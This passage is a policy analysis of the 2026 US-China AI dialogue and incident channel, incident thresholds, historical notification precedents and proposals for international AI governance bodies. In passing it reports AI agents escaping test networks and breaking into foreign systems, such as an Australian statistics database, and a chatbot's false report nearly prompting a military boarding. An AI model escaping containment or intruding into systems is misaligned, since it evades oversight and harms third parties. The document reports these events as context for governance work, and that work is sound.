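The September agreement deals with the third step, notification. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (roughly "What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?"), a commentary by Wang (2026), describes eight hours of talks at JPMorgan's headquarters. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US proposed alerts for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Greer kept chip export controls off the agenda. The day after the talks, Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026) reported that Bessent spoke of an emergency hotline and named out-of-control agents among the main risks.

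President Trump and President Xi then met in Washington, and both governments published the results on 26 September. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and the Chinese foreign ministry's one-page statement describe the same two arrangements in different terms.

| | White House | China's foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | China-US AI Dialogue |
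| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI-related incidents |
| What counts as an incident | Not stated | Not stated |
| Staff, deadlines, duties after an alert | Not stated | Not stated |

The White House said that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese statement kept the ordinary Chinese term for AI. The difference does not matter if Washington uses the new term for all AI. But if American officials came to reserve it for the most advanced systems, an attack by agents running on an older open-weight model could count as an AI incident in Beijing and not in Washington.

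Bessent has also described the channel as a way for each government to report incidents involving its own models. That works for a model running on its developer's servers. But suppose someone in Brazil downloads a Chinese open-weight model and it breaks into an American hospital. The Chinese government may not know about it, Brazil isn't a party to the agreement, and the United States is the victim.

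At the summit, the two sides separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. One office might therefore handle an AI error in a weapons system while another handles an incident involving an AI agent in a power company's network, although nobody may know in the first hour which of the two has happened.

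Two days after the statements came out, a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether China had given up its broader approach to AI governance for the limited one that Americans prefer. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the UN should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to keep in touch with the United States through the bilateral dialogue, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). China seems to regard the dialogue as an addition to its UN policy, which makes the dialogue easier to accept but also easier to neglect.

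### Did the November exchange take place?

In early October Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited someone close to the Chinese negotiators in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (roughly "What will the November China-US AI dialogue discuss?"). According to this source, time had been short in September, so the two sides planned to take up concrete questions in November. Yuyuan Tantian wanted them to settle which behaviour counts as serious loss of control, which events each side must report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report.

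On 10 November Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that the two countries expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (*The Straits Times*, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The next day Bessent announced a more definite result, that humans should take part in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him applying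 the rule first to "any military decisions" and then only to "major" operations. A drone that picks its own target would violate the first version but might be allowed under the second.

Neither account mentions the incident channel or a session of the dialogue. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (roughly "What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?"; Abiri, 2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month. As of 5 December, neither government appears to have published an account of a separate session. Officials may have met privately in Shenzhen, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the dialogue. Either way, no alert threshold, contact office or deadline has become public. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

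Little is known about the hotline's staffing. Bessent has led the American side, but the Treasury does not test frontier models, so it would depend on other agencies or companies to tell it what an alert meant. In late September Wang noted that no Chinese official had clearly taken charge of the hotline.

Abiri calls the agreement a good first step but points out that a notice comes only after something has gone wrong. Abiri argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods would begin that discussion. But Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

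### What counts as an incident?

The OECD has done the most work on definitions. Since 2024 it has defined an *AI incident* as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an *AI hazard*. The distinction matters because many of the most informative events, including most near misses, harm nobody.

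In one case, an agent in a laboratory finds a way out of its closed test network, but a monitor stops it before it reaches the internet. The other case is the intrusion into the Australian statistics service.

| Threshold for an alert | Near miss in a laboratory | Agent in a foreign system |
|---|---|---|
| Harm has occurred | No alert | Doubtful, if the agent damaged nothing and took no personal data |
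| Harm could plausibly follow | Alert | Alert |
| An agent entered a system abroad without permission | No alert | Alert |
| The event threatens national security | Only if the developer's own government sees a threat | Depends on which government decides |

The last row is close to the American proposal of September, and it is the most open to dispute. Australia might consider any intrusion into a government database a security matter, while Washington might see a harmless mistake involving statistics. Wang says the main unsettled question between China and the United States is who decides that a threat is serious, and whether one side can set the threshold alone.

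Wang also retells a CNN report of an incident that fits neither case. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an American military analyst reportedly used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot produced a false report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst spotted the error. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. If the report is accurate, a chatbot's mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship, even though no agent escaped and nobody broke into a computer. Wang suspects the story prompted the agreement, because CNN published it two days before the New York talks, but the timing alone is weak evidence.

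A low threshold would catch all three cases but produce many more alerts. According to Wang, the British research group CLTR recorded 306 loss-of-control incidents in July 2026, or about ten a day. Suppose three incidents in such a month are serious, and the alert rule catches all three but also flags a tenth of the other 303. The other government would get about 33 alerts, only one in eleven of them about a serious incident. Technical staff could cope with that number, but a president's office would soon stop paying attention. It would make sense to set a low threshold for messages between specialists and a high one for messages between leaders.

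Specialists would also need a common form. In 2025 the OECD published a framework for reporting AI incidents. Its 29 criteria, only some of them mandatory, cover what happened and when, who suffered harm and how badly, which system was involved, and what it was doing. Countries can keep their own laws on who must report and still produce records that others can compare. If three countries have each recorded an agent that reused passwords it found on a server, an analyst could find all three records.

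The framework is better suited to learning from past incidents than to handling emergencies. In the first hour, the victim may not know that an AI was involved, let alone which one. A first alert might need only the time, the affected system, the signs of intrusion and a telephone number, with the full report to follow. The framework is also voluntary, and China is not an OECD member. The OECD's own incident monitor relies on news reports, so it will not capture near misses that companies keep private.

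### The hotline, the convention and the emergency teams

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written text leaves less room for misunderstanding, and operators at both ends tested it every hour. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, President Johnson used it to explain that American aircraft flying towards the fighting were going to help a damaged American ship, the *Liberty*. Soviet commanders might otherwise have mistaken the flights for an attack.

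The hotline worked because Johnson knew where the aircraft were going and could order them back. In an AI incident, a president may know less than the developer's staff. In a hypothetical case, a developer might take 24 hours to realise that an intruder is its own agent and 12 more to inform its government, and officials might spend another 12 deciding what to say. The message would then arrive after about 48 hours, whether the hotline took a second or an hour to deliver it. A fast line to Beijing would therefore save little time unless developers also had a fast way to alert Washington and a duty to use it.

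A hotline also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked for a call with the Chinese defence minister. China declined, although the equipment was in place. Even so, the hotline is a good model for the rare AI event that a government could mistake for an act of war. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that a technical event could look like an attack because the two countries have no shared criteria for giving notice and no common understanding of how to respond.

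The second model is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which states adopted in September 1986 after the Soviet Union failed to notify other countries promptly about Chernobyl. The reactor exploded on 26 April, but the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until the evening of the 28th, when radiation had already set off alarms at a Swedish power plant. The convention requires a state to "forthwith" tell other states that may be affected what happened, when and where, either directly or through the IAEA. The duty applies when radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety there. It doesn't cover an accident that stays inside the plant, so an equivalent threshold for AI would cover the Australian intrusion but probably not the laboratory near miss.

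The convention has three advantages that an AI equivalent would lack. Neighbours can measure radiation, so staying silent is risky for the state responsible. A reactor stays in one place, so it is clear which government must give the warning. And governments license nuclear operators and can require them to report. An AI agent's traffic, by contrast, may pass through several countries and resemble that of a human hacker. The developer, the data centre and the user may be in three different states, and each state can expect another to give the warning. Few governments require developers to report incidents to them.

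Better treaty drafting could fix some of these problems. An AI convention could require whichever state first learns of an incident to give notice of it, and require every member to pass a law making its developers report incidents. The detection problem is harder to fix through a treaty, because it requires better monitoring by developers and better record-keeping by victims.

Computer emergency response teams come closest to what most AI incidents need. The first began work at Carnegie Mellon University in late 1988, weeks after the Morris worm, a program written by a student, spread out of control and disabled thousands of computers. FIRST, an association formed in 1990, now links hundreds of teams around the world. Its members mark each message with a colour that shows how widely recipients may share it. A red message is for named recipients only, and anyone may publish a message marked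 clear.

In the Australian case, one team could have sent another the times, network addresses and accounts involved and asked for help tracing them, without knowing whether the intruder was a criminal, a spy or an AI agent in a test. This model therefore depends less than the others on attribution, which is often the difficulty with AI. Its weakness is that a team can warn a developer but usually can't order it to stop an agent or hand over the transcript showing what the agent was trying to do. Many teams would also have to learn to read such transcripts.

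### Telling a rival about a weakness

A useful warning can reveal a lot to a rival government. If an American developer reports that its agent got through a widely used firewall, Beijing learns that the firewall has a flaw and that the developer has a model that can find it. Chinese developers worry about revealing the same kind of information to Washington, and developers in both countries fear lawsuits and regulators at home.

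Foreigners have reason to fear that a flaw mentioned in an alert to China or the United States could reach people who would exploit it. Since 2021 China has required companies to report newly discovered flaws in their products to its industry ministry within two days, and it restricts what they may tell organisations abroad. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw its agencies find or keep it secret for intelligence work.

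The simplest answer is to share only what victims need at first. A victim needs to know which accounts to block and which machines to check, but not how the developer trained the model. A fuller explanation can wait until the software's maker has repaired the flaw. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, similarly suggested that cooperation might begin with limited, non-sensitive technical information. Chan also warned that distrust could hinder even that.

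People who report near misses need a different kind of protection. American pilots can report their mistakes to a programme run by the space agency NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes names from the reports, and pilots who report promptly can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. Developers might be more open with a similar body than with a regulator. But anonymity works in aviation because there are so many pilots. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a report detailed enough to be useful might also reveal which one submitted it.

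If a government doesn't disclose that an AI agent escaped from a test and broke into foreign systems, the victim may still discover the intrusion, trace it to an American or Chinese developer and conclude that the developer's government ordered it. Admitting the accident early is the easiest way to prevent that mistake, provided the other side believes it. But a government that had launched a deliberate attack could also claim that an agent had escaped. To be believed, an honest government would have to back its claim with the agent's records, which are what the developer least wants to share.

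## Would a new international body govern AI security better?

An international body that both the United States and China trusted could examine an escaped agent's records and report whether an intrusion was an accident. Nobody has created one, and none of the main proposals gives the two countries a strong enough reason to do so. A new body would be most useful for investigating incidents across borders and checking that states keep to limits on frontier models, because nobody currently has the power to do either. For most other work, giving existing institutions more money and staff would probably bring results sooner.

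### Four models

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) lists eight functions that international institutions might perform and groups them into four models. It leaves open whether new or existing bodies should do this work. The last column of the table shows who had taken up part of the work by December 2026.

| Model | Function | Precedents | Main weakness | Who does part of it now |
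|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what scientists agree on | Climate and ozone panels | Thin evidence; political pressure | UN Scientific Panel; International AI Safety Report |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | IAEA; aviation and money-laundering bodies | Rules date quickly; states may not join | Standards bodies, the G7, the network of institutes; the EU in its own market |
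| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more countries access to advanced AI | Vaccine and disease funds; nuclear fuel bank | Dual use; users lack skills and infrastructure | WAICO plans training; no shared frontier model |
| AI Safety Project | Give leading safety researchers computing power and models | CERN; the ITER fusion project | Companies own the models; laboratories lose researchers | Joint tests and research agendas; no shared laboratory |

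The scientific commission is the closest to existing, because the UN's Scientific Panel does much of what Ho and colleagues described. The Panel has faced both problems they predicted, political opposition and thin evidence. Governments approve the main summaries of its best-known precedent, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), line by line. This takes days of argument but makes it awkward for them to disown the text later. The AI Panel skips this step, so it can work faster, but no government has agreed to anything in its report.

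The standards and monitoring organisation would do the most for AI security, and its three precedents work in different ways. The IAEA inspects nuclear material itself. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards and audits how governments supervise their airlines, without inspecting each airline. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, has no founding treaty. Its members assess one another and publish lists of countries with serious weaknesses, and banks then treat business from those countries with more suspicion.

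If states were reluctant to join an AI organisation, its members could adapt the FATF's approach and close their markets to models from any country that failed to supervise its developers. This might work against a small country that hosted one careless company. It would work badly against the United States, because US companies supply many of the models that members want to buy and the FATF's lists get much of their force from the US banking system.

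A body that provides shared access to AI models could resemble the IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan, a reserve of low-enriched uranium for states whose normal supply fails. A similar reserve for AI might have helped the foreign customers who lost Anthropic's models overnight in June 2026. But it would have to screen its users as carefully as a developer does. It would also need either its own copy of the model weights, which thieves would want, or a contract with a company whose government could order it to stop providing access.

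A ministry gains little from access if none of its staff are trained to use it. At WAICO's launch, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That would be ten places per country per year if 100 countries shared them equally.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, lets its members share machines that none of them would buy alone. Safety researchers could share computing power in the same way, but what they need most is access to frontier models, which belong to companies. Ho and colleagues also worried that a joint project would take safety researchers away from the laboratories that build dangerous models, where their work may be most useful.

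Monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips remain the least international of the eight functions. Ho and colleagues expected adequate monitoring between rival powers to be "highly difficult", though they thought the powers might share an interest in safety. They suggested, more speculatively, that a share in advanced AI could persuade states to accept monitoring.

### The case for existing bodies

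Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, argue that proposals for an AI body modelled on the IAEA or IPCC fit badly with how states and institutions now behave. States see AI as a source of military and economic advantage, and there is no world government to make them keep their promises, so each has reason to doubt the others. Good institutions could reduce that distrust by helping states communicate. But existing institutions have many more members than they did after the Second World War, face more complicated problems and have been slow to adapt. The new bodies that governments created to compensate often had overlapping tasks. A new AI organisation would face the same rivalry between states and add to the overlap.

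Recent history gives this argument some support. Fifteen founding members launched the Global Partnership on AI in 2020 to promote responsible use of the technology. Roberts and colleagues found that even this fairly small group had made little progress towards meaningful rules. In July 2024 it merged its work with the OECD's. WAICO had one known ratification almost four months after its signing ceremony. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, already has legal powers but too few people to use them, so new inspectors could start work as soon as it hired them.

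Roberts and colleagues therefore want governments to strengthen existing bodies and coordinate them better. Some of their evidence shows how much strengthening those bodies need. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to apply its policy tools. Every member of the G20 supports fairness in AI, yet European lawmakers have restricted facial recognition on grounds of fairness while China, citing social stability, allows systems that recognise ethnicity. Extra staff would help with the first problem but not the second, because governments have not agreed on what fairness requires.

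The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reaches a similar position by predicting that a *regime complex* will govern AI. This is a set of overlapping arrangements with different members and tasks, in which no institution has authority over the rest. In spring 2023, Sam Altman and two other OpenAI founders had proposed an IAEA for superintelligence, and António Guterres soon supported the idea. Less than a year later, Carnegie judged that the search for a single solution had faded.

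Carnegie gives three reasons why this could suit AI. Different bodies can work on science, access and military use at the same time. Governments can choose the members to fit the task, with every state in one forum and only a few capable ones in another. And they can begin with voluntary rules while treaties are still years away.

The prediction has come true. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, counted 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide in November 2025. But overlapping bodies also emerge when nobody coordinates, so we can't infer much from their number about whether the arrangement works.

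### Overlap as waste and as insurance

Overlapping bodies can still leave gaps. If an AI agent being tested in California enters a database in Canberra, the incident may fall outside the EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention and the UN's cyber norms. Each exemption is reasonable, but together they leave the victim with no one to contact for help.

Duplication also creates extra work. If ten bodies each had their own form for reporting incidents, analysts would need 45 conversion tables to translate between every pair of forms, but only ten if they translated each form into a common one. Duplication is hardest on countries with few diplomats, because they can't send somebody to every meeting.

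Carnegie also worries about *forum shopping*, in which a government uses whichever body suits it or founds a rival. There are already signs of this. China promotes the UN and WAICO, the United States prefers Pax Silica, and Britain plans to use the G20. Carnegie contrasts climate policy, in which treaties, science panels and funds form a somewhat coherent whole, with cyberspace, where disputes between major powers produced extreme fragmentation. AI's politics are closer to those of cyberspace, although AI has a science panel like the one for climate.

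The argument for overlapping forums is that one can work while another is stuck. If three forums each had an independent 70% chance of deadlock, all three would be stuck only 34% of the time. But the same two governments cause much of the deadlock in each, so all three are more likely to be stuck at once than this figure suggests. Overlap helps most when one of the forums operates without those governments. The testing network has made progress without China, though it can't examine a Chinese company's unreleased model.

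Overlap between institutions is more useful for some tasks than others. Two institutes that test the same model may catch each other's mistakes, and rival scientific reports can expose a weak conclusion. But having two definitions of a serious incident, or two emergency numbers, only wastes time. A small secretariat would remove much of this waste by keeping one set of definitions and one list of contacts, without having authority over anyone.

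### A framework with annexes

Camelli and de Mooij, of New York University's Center on International Cooperation, want governments to combine the scattered initiatives into one framework instrument. States would agree on a main text and put the details in six annexes. The Chicago Convention shows the advantage of this design, because its members can update the technical annexes without ratifying the whole treaty again.

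The first annex matters most for AI security. It would set out common tests for frontier models, shared categories of risk, and thresholds for mandatory disclosure. The third would link regional computing centres, datasets and perhaps a voluntary fund. The fifth would help regulators recognise one another's work, so developers might not have to repeat the same test in every country. The other three cover reliable information, governments' use of AI, and options for a permanent institution, which might be a council, an observatory or a mechanism linking existing agencies. The proposal therefore postpones deciding whether to create a new body.

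Annexes also make it easy to postpone the hardest dispute. When members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, they left the sharing of virus samples, and of vaccines made from them, to an annex they had yet to negotiate. Negotiators of an AI framework could likewise leave thresholds for disclosure to a later annex.

Camelli and de Mooij planned to develop the framework over the first two Global Dialogues, in July 2026 and May 2027, and wrote that the credibility of the process would depend on the first. That meeting ended with a summary by its chairs. But the Dialogue is not a negotiating forum, and the General Assembly gave it no new money from the UN's regular budget. Delegates would have to move very quickly to finish six annexes by the second meeting.

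### Treaties written before a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) sets out what governments should have ready for the crisis that Chatham House expects to break the deadlock. It recommends draft treaties in separate modules, with "red lines" that define unacceptable risks. States could adopt only the modules they needed. One module might require a developer to shut down an escaped agent, and another might require the developer's government to let foreign investigators see the records.

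They also want AI security institutes to have formal powers in a crisis, not just an advisory role. Governments would fund this and decide beforehand which events trigger emergency powers and how elected representatives keep control of them. Institutes would need tools to use these powers, such as tested procedures for shutting down a model, and experts in different countries would need to know one another before a crisis.

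Such preparation proved useful after Chernobyl. Within five months of the accident, states were able to adopt a convention on notifying each other of nuclear accidents, partly because the IAEA already existed and had published guidelines on such warnings the year before. Wilkinson and colleagues find a similar pattern in finance, where the crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter rules for banks. That board also grew out of an older forum.

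An AI disaster may make states blame one another instead of cooperating, especially if nobody can prove whose agent caused it. COVID-19 killed millions of people, but governments still responded separately and took until 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement, without the United States.

The events of 2026 partly fit the Chatham House argument. After the Hugging Face break-in, governments held a Security Council meeting, signed declarations and agreed on a channel between Washington and Beijing, but they accepted no binding limits, as one would expect if only a much worse event can break the deadlock. But the argument is hard to refute, because its supporters can always reply that an event that produced no treaty wasn't bad enough.

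The effort of preparing texts in advance is still small compared with the problems it could prevent. Ministers who start drafting during an emergency are more likely to grant powers that they later regret, and countries without a draft of their own will have to negotiate over someone else's.

### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November 2026, Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. More than 250 people from governments, companies, testing institutes, universities and civil society took part, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in 2026, up from three in 2017.

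Guterres used the summit to ask for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, but reports differ on how much he asked for. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) quotes him as asking states "to develop within the next year" a framework with "independent and credible oversight". allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports a weaker request, that states "begin discussions" on one, which a government could meet by attending a meeting.

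The framework would contain shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models, with help for countries that can't manage these alone. Guterres didn't specify who would carry out the oversight or what would happen to a state that refused it. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to meet the deadline. For comparison, the UN took 21 months to go from agreeing on a scientific panel with no power over anyone, in September 2024, to the panel's first report.

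Participants also issued a Call to Action urging governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI skills and equipment in the global South. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes a proposal for regional pools of AI chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power. Guterres has separately proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building.

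In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The Paris Call of 9 November was more cautious about institutions and commits its signatories only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for incidents would help (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

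The Paris Call is more specific about testing. Signatories promise to develop a common evaluation framework, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, and keep them in a shared public collection. Developers promise to be able to shut down their models during training and internal use, which would cover the period when OpenAI's agents escaped. The signatories also want the existing network of testing institutes to help make results comparable, so this part needs no new organisation.

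By the Bridgetown summit, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the declaration. When *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on the launch, the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the US treasury secretary had joined the discussions. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. It sets no shared limits on risk, so two companies could both honour it and still disagree about when a model is too dangerous to release.

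### Who would accept what?

| Question | Framework with annexes | Treaties prepared for a crisis | Bridgetown framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join? | All UN members, with companies taking part | Willing states; the US and China for limits on frontier models | All states, in principle |
| What would it verify? | Tests and disclosures | Compliance with agreed red lines; methods still to be chosen | Not specified, beyond independent oversight |
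| How fast could it act? | Not before May 2027 | Perhaps within months of a crisis | By November 2027, if states meet the deadline |
| Who pays? | Voluntary contributions so far | Governments, through their institutes | Undecided |
| Why might the US accept? | Fewer duplicate tests for its companies | A disaster makes refusal more costly | Little reason at present |
| Why might China accept? | A central role for the UN | The same fear of disaster | A central role for the UN |
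| Why might other states accept? | Computing power and a say in the rules | Faster help and access to evidence | Funding, testing skills and a say in the rules |

President Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Mutual recognition of tests would be easier for his administration to accept, because it could spare American companies some of the foreign regulation that the administration complains about. But other countries would then have to rely on American tests that are voluntary and partly secret.

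China is unlikely to accept checks that expose model weights, but it could accept an arrangement in which each government tested its own developers and reported the results. The United States might accept this too. Such an agreement would verify very little. The two powers are most likely to accept the body that does least to reassure everyone else, unless verification methods improve or a crisis changes what they are willing to reveal.

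States without frontier models have better reasons to join, since they gain influence and give up almost nothing. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion of AI. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted power over developers as well as a part in the discussions. When asked, she agreed that a developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency.

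Mottley wants the switch to be a condition of sale, which wouldn't require a treaty. Barbados is a small customer, but thirty countries that bought together could insist on such a clause. It would protect them if a model they used began to misbehave, but it wouldn't stop an agent in California from attacking the bank. To stop such an attack, Barbados would need a right to make the developer, or the developer's government, shut the agent down. The Paris Call recognises that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage across borders, but it creates no court or compensation fund for the victims.

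### Power and capture

There is a serious objection behind Trump's slogan. If an authority could stop any training run, the governments that controlled it could use it to stop a rival's research. A joint project that built the world's most capable model would hold the kind of concentrated power that Yoshua Bengio warned the Security Council about. If a single body approved a flawed safety test, developers everywhere would rely on it.

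Founders could divide the power, for instance by having one body write the rules and another inspect, and by requiring several governments to approve a shutdown. Each safeguard has drawbacks. Suppose five governments vote independently, and each would approve a justified shutdown 80% of the time. If all five must agree, the shutdown goes ahead only 33% of the time. If three are enough, it goes ahead 94% of the time, but three allied governments could also shut down a competitor. No voting rule removes both dangers, but making emergency orders expire after a few days unless a larger majority renews them would limit the damage from a bad order.

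Companies could also gain control of the body meant to supervise them. Roberts and colleagues point out that businesses have the least to gain from strict rules but are heavily involved in writing technical standards. In 2020, the digital rights group Access Now left the Partnership on AI, which technology companies had helped to found, after concluding that the partnership had failed to change its corporate members' attitudes. Camelli and de Mooij fear that small states will have to negotiate with companies as well as other governments.

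A new body couldn't realistically exclude companies, because they hold most of the information about what their models can do. They could be required to supply evidence without having a vote on the rules or a say in who inspects them. A body funded by voluntary contributions may come to depend on the richest donors, which in this field are the companies it oversees. Wilkinson and colleagues cite annual private AI investment of $110 billion in the United States. A compulsory levy of 0.1% on that sum would raise $110 million a year, and if governments collected it, no company could threaten to withdraw its share.

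A body with less power would be less worth capturing. An investigator of cross-border incidents could be allowed to see an AI agent's records and publish its findings, but not to license models, hold weights or stop training. The US and China would still have to give foreigners access to their companies' records, but they could limit it to a single incident, which is much less than a permanent inspectorate would need.
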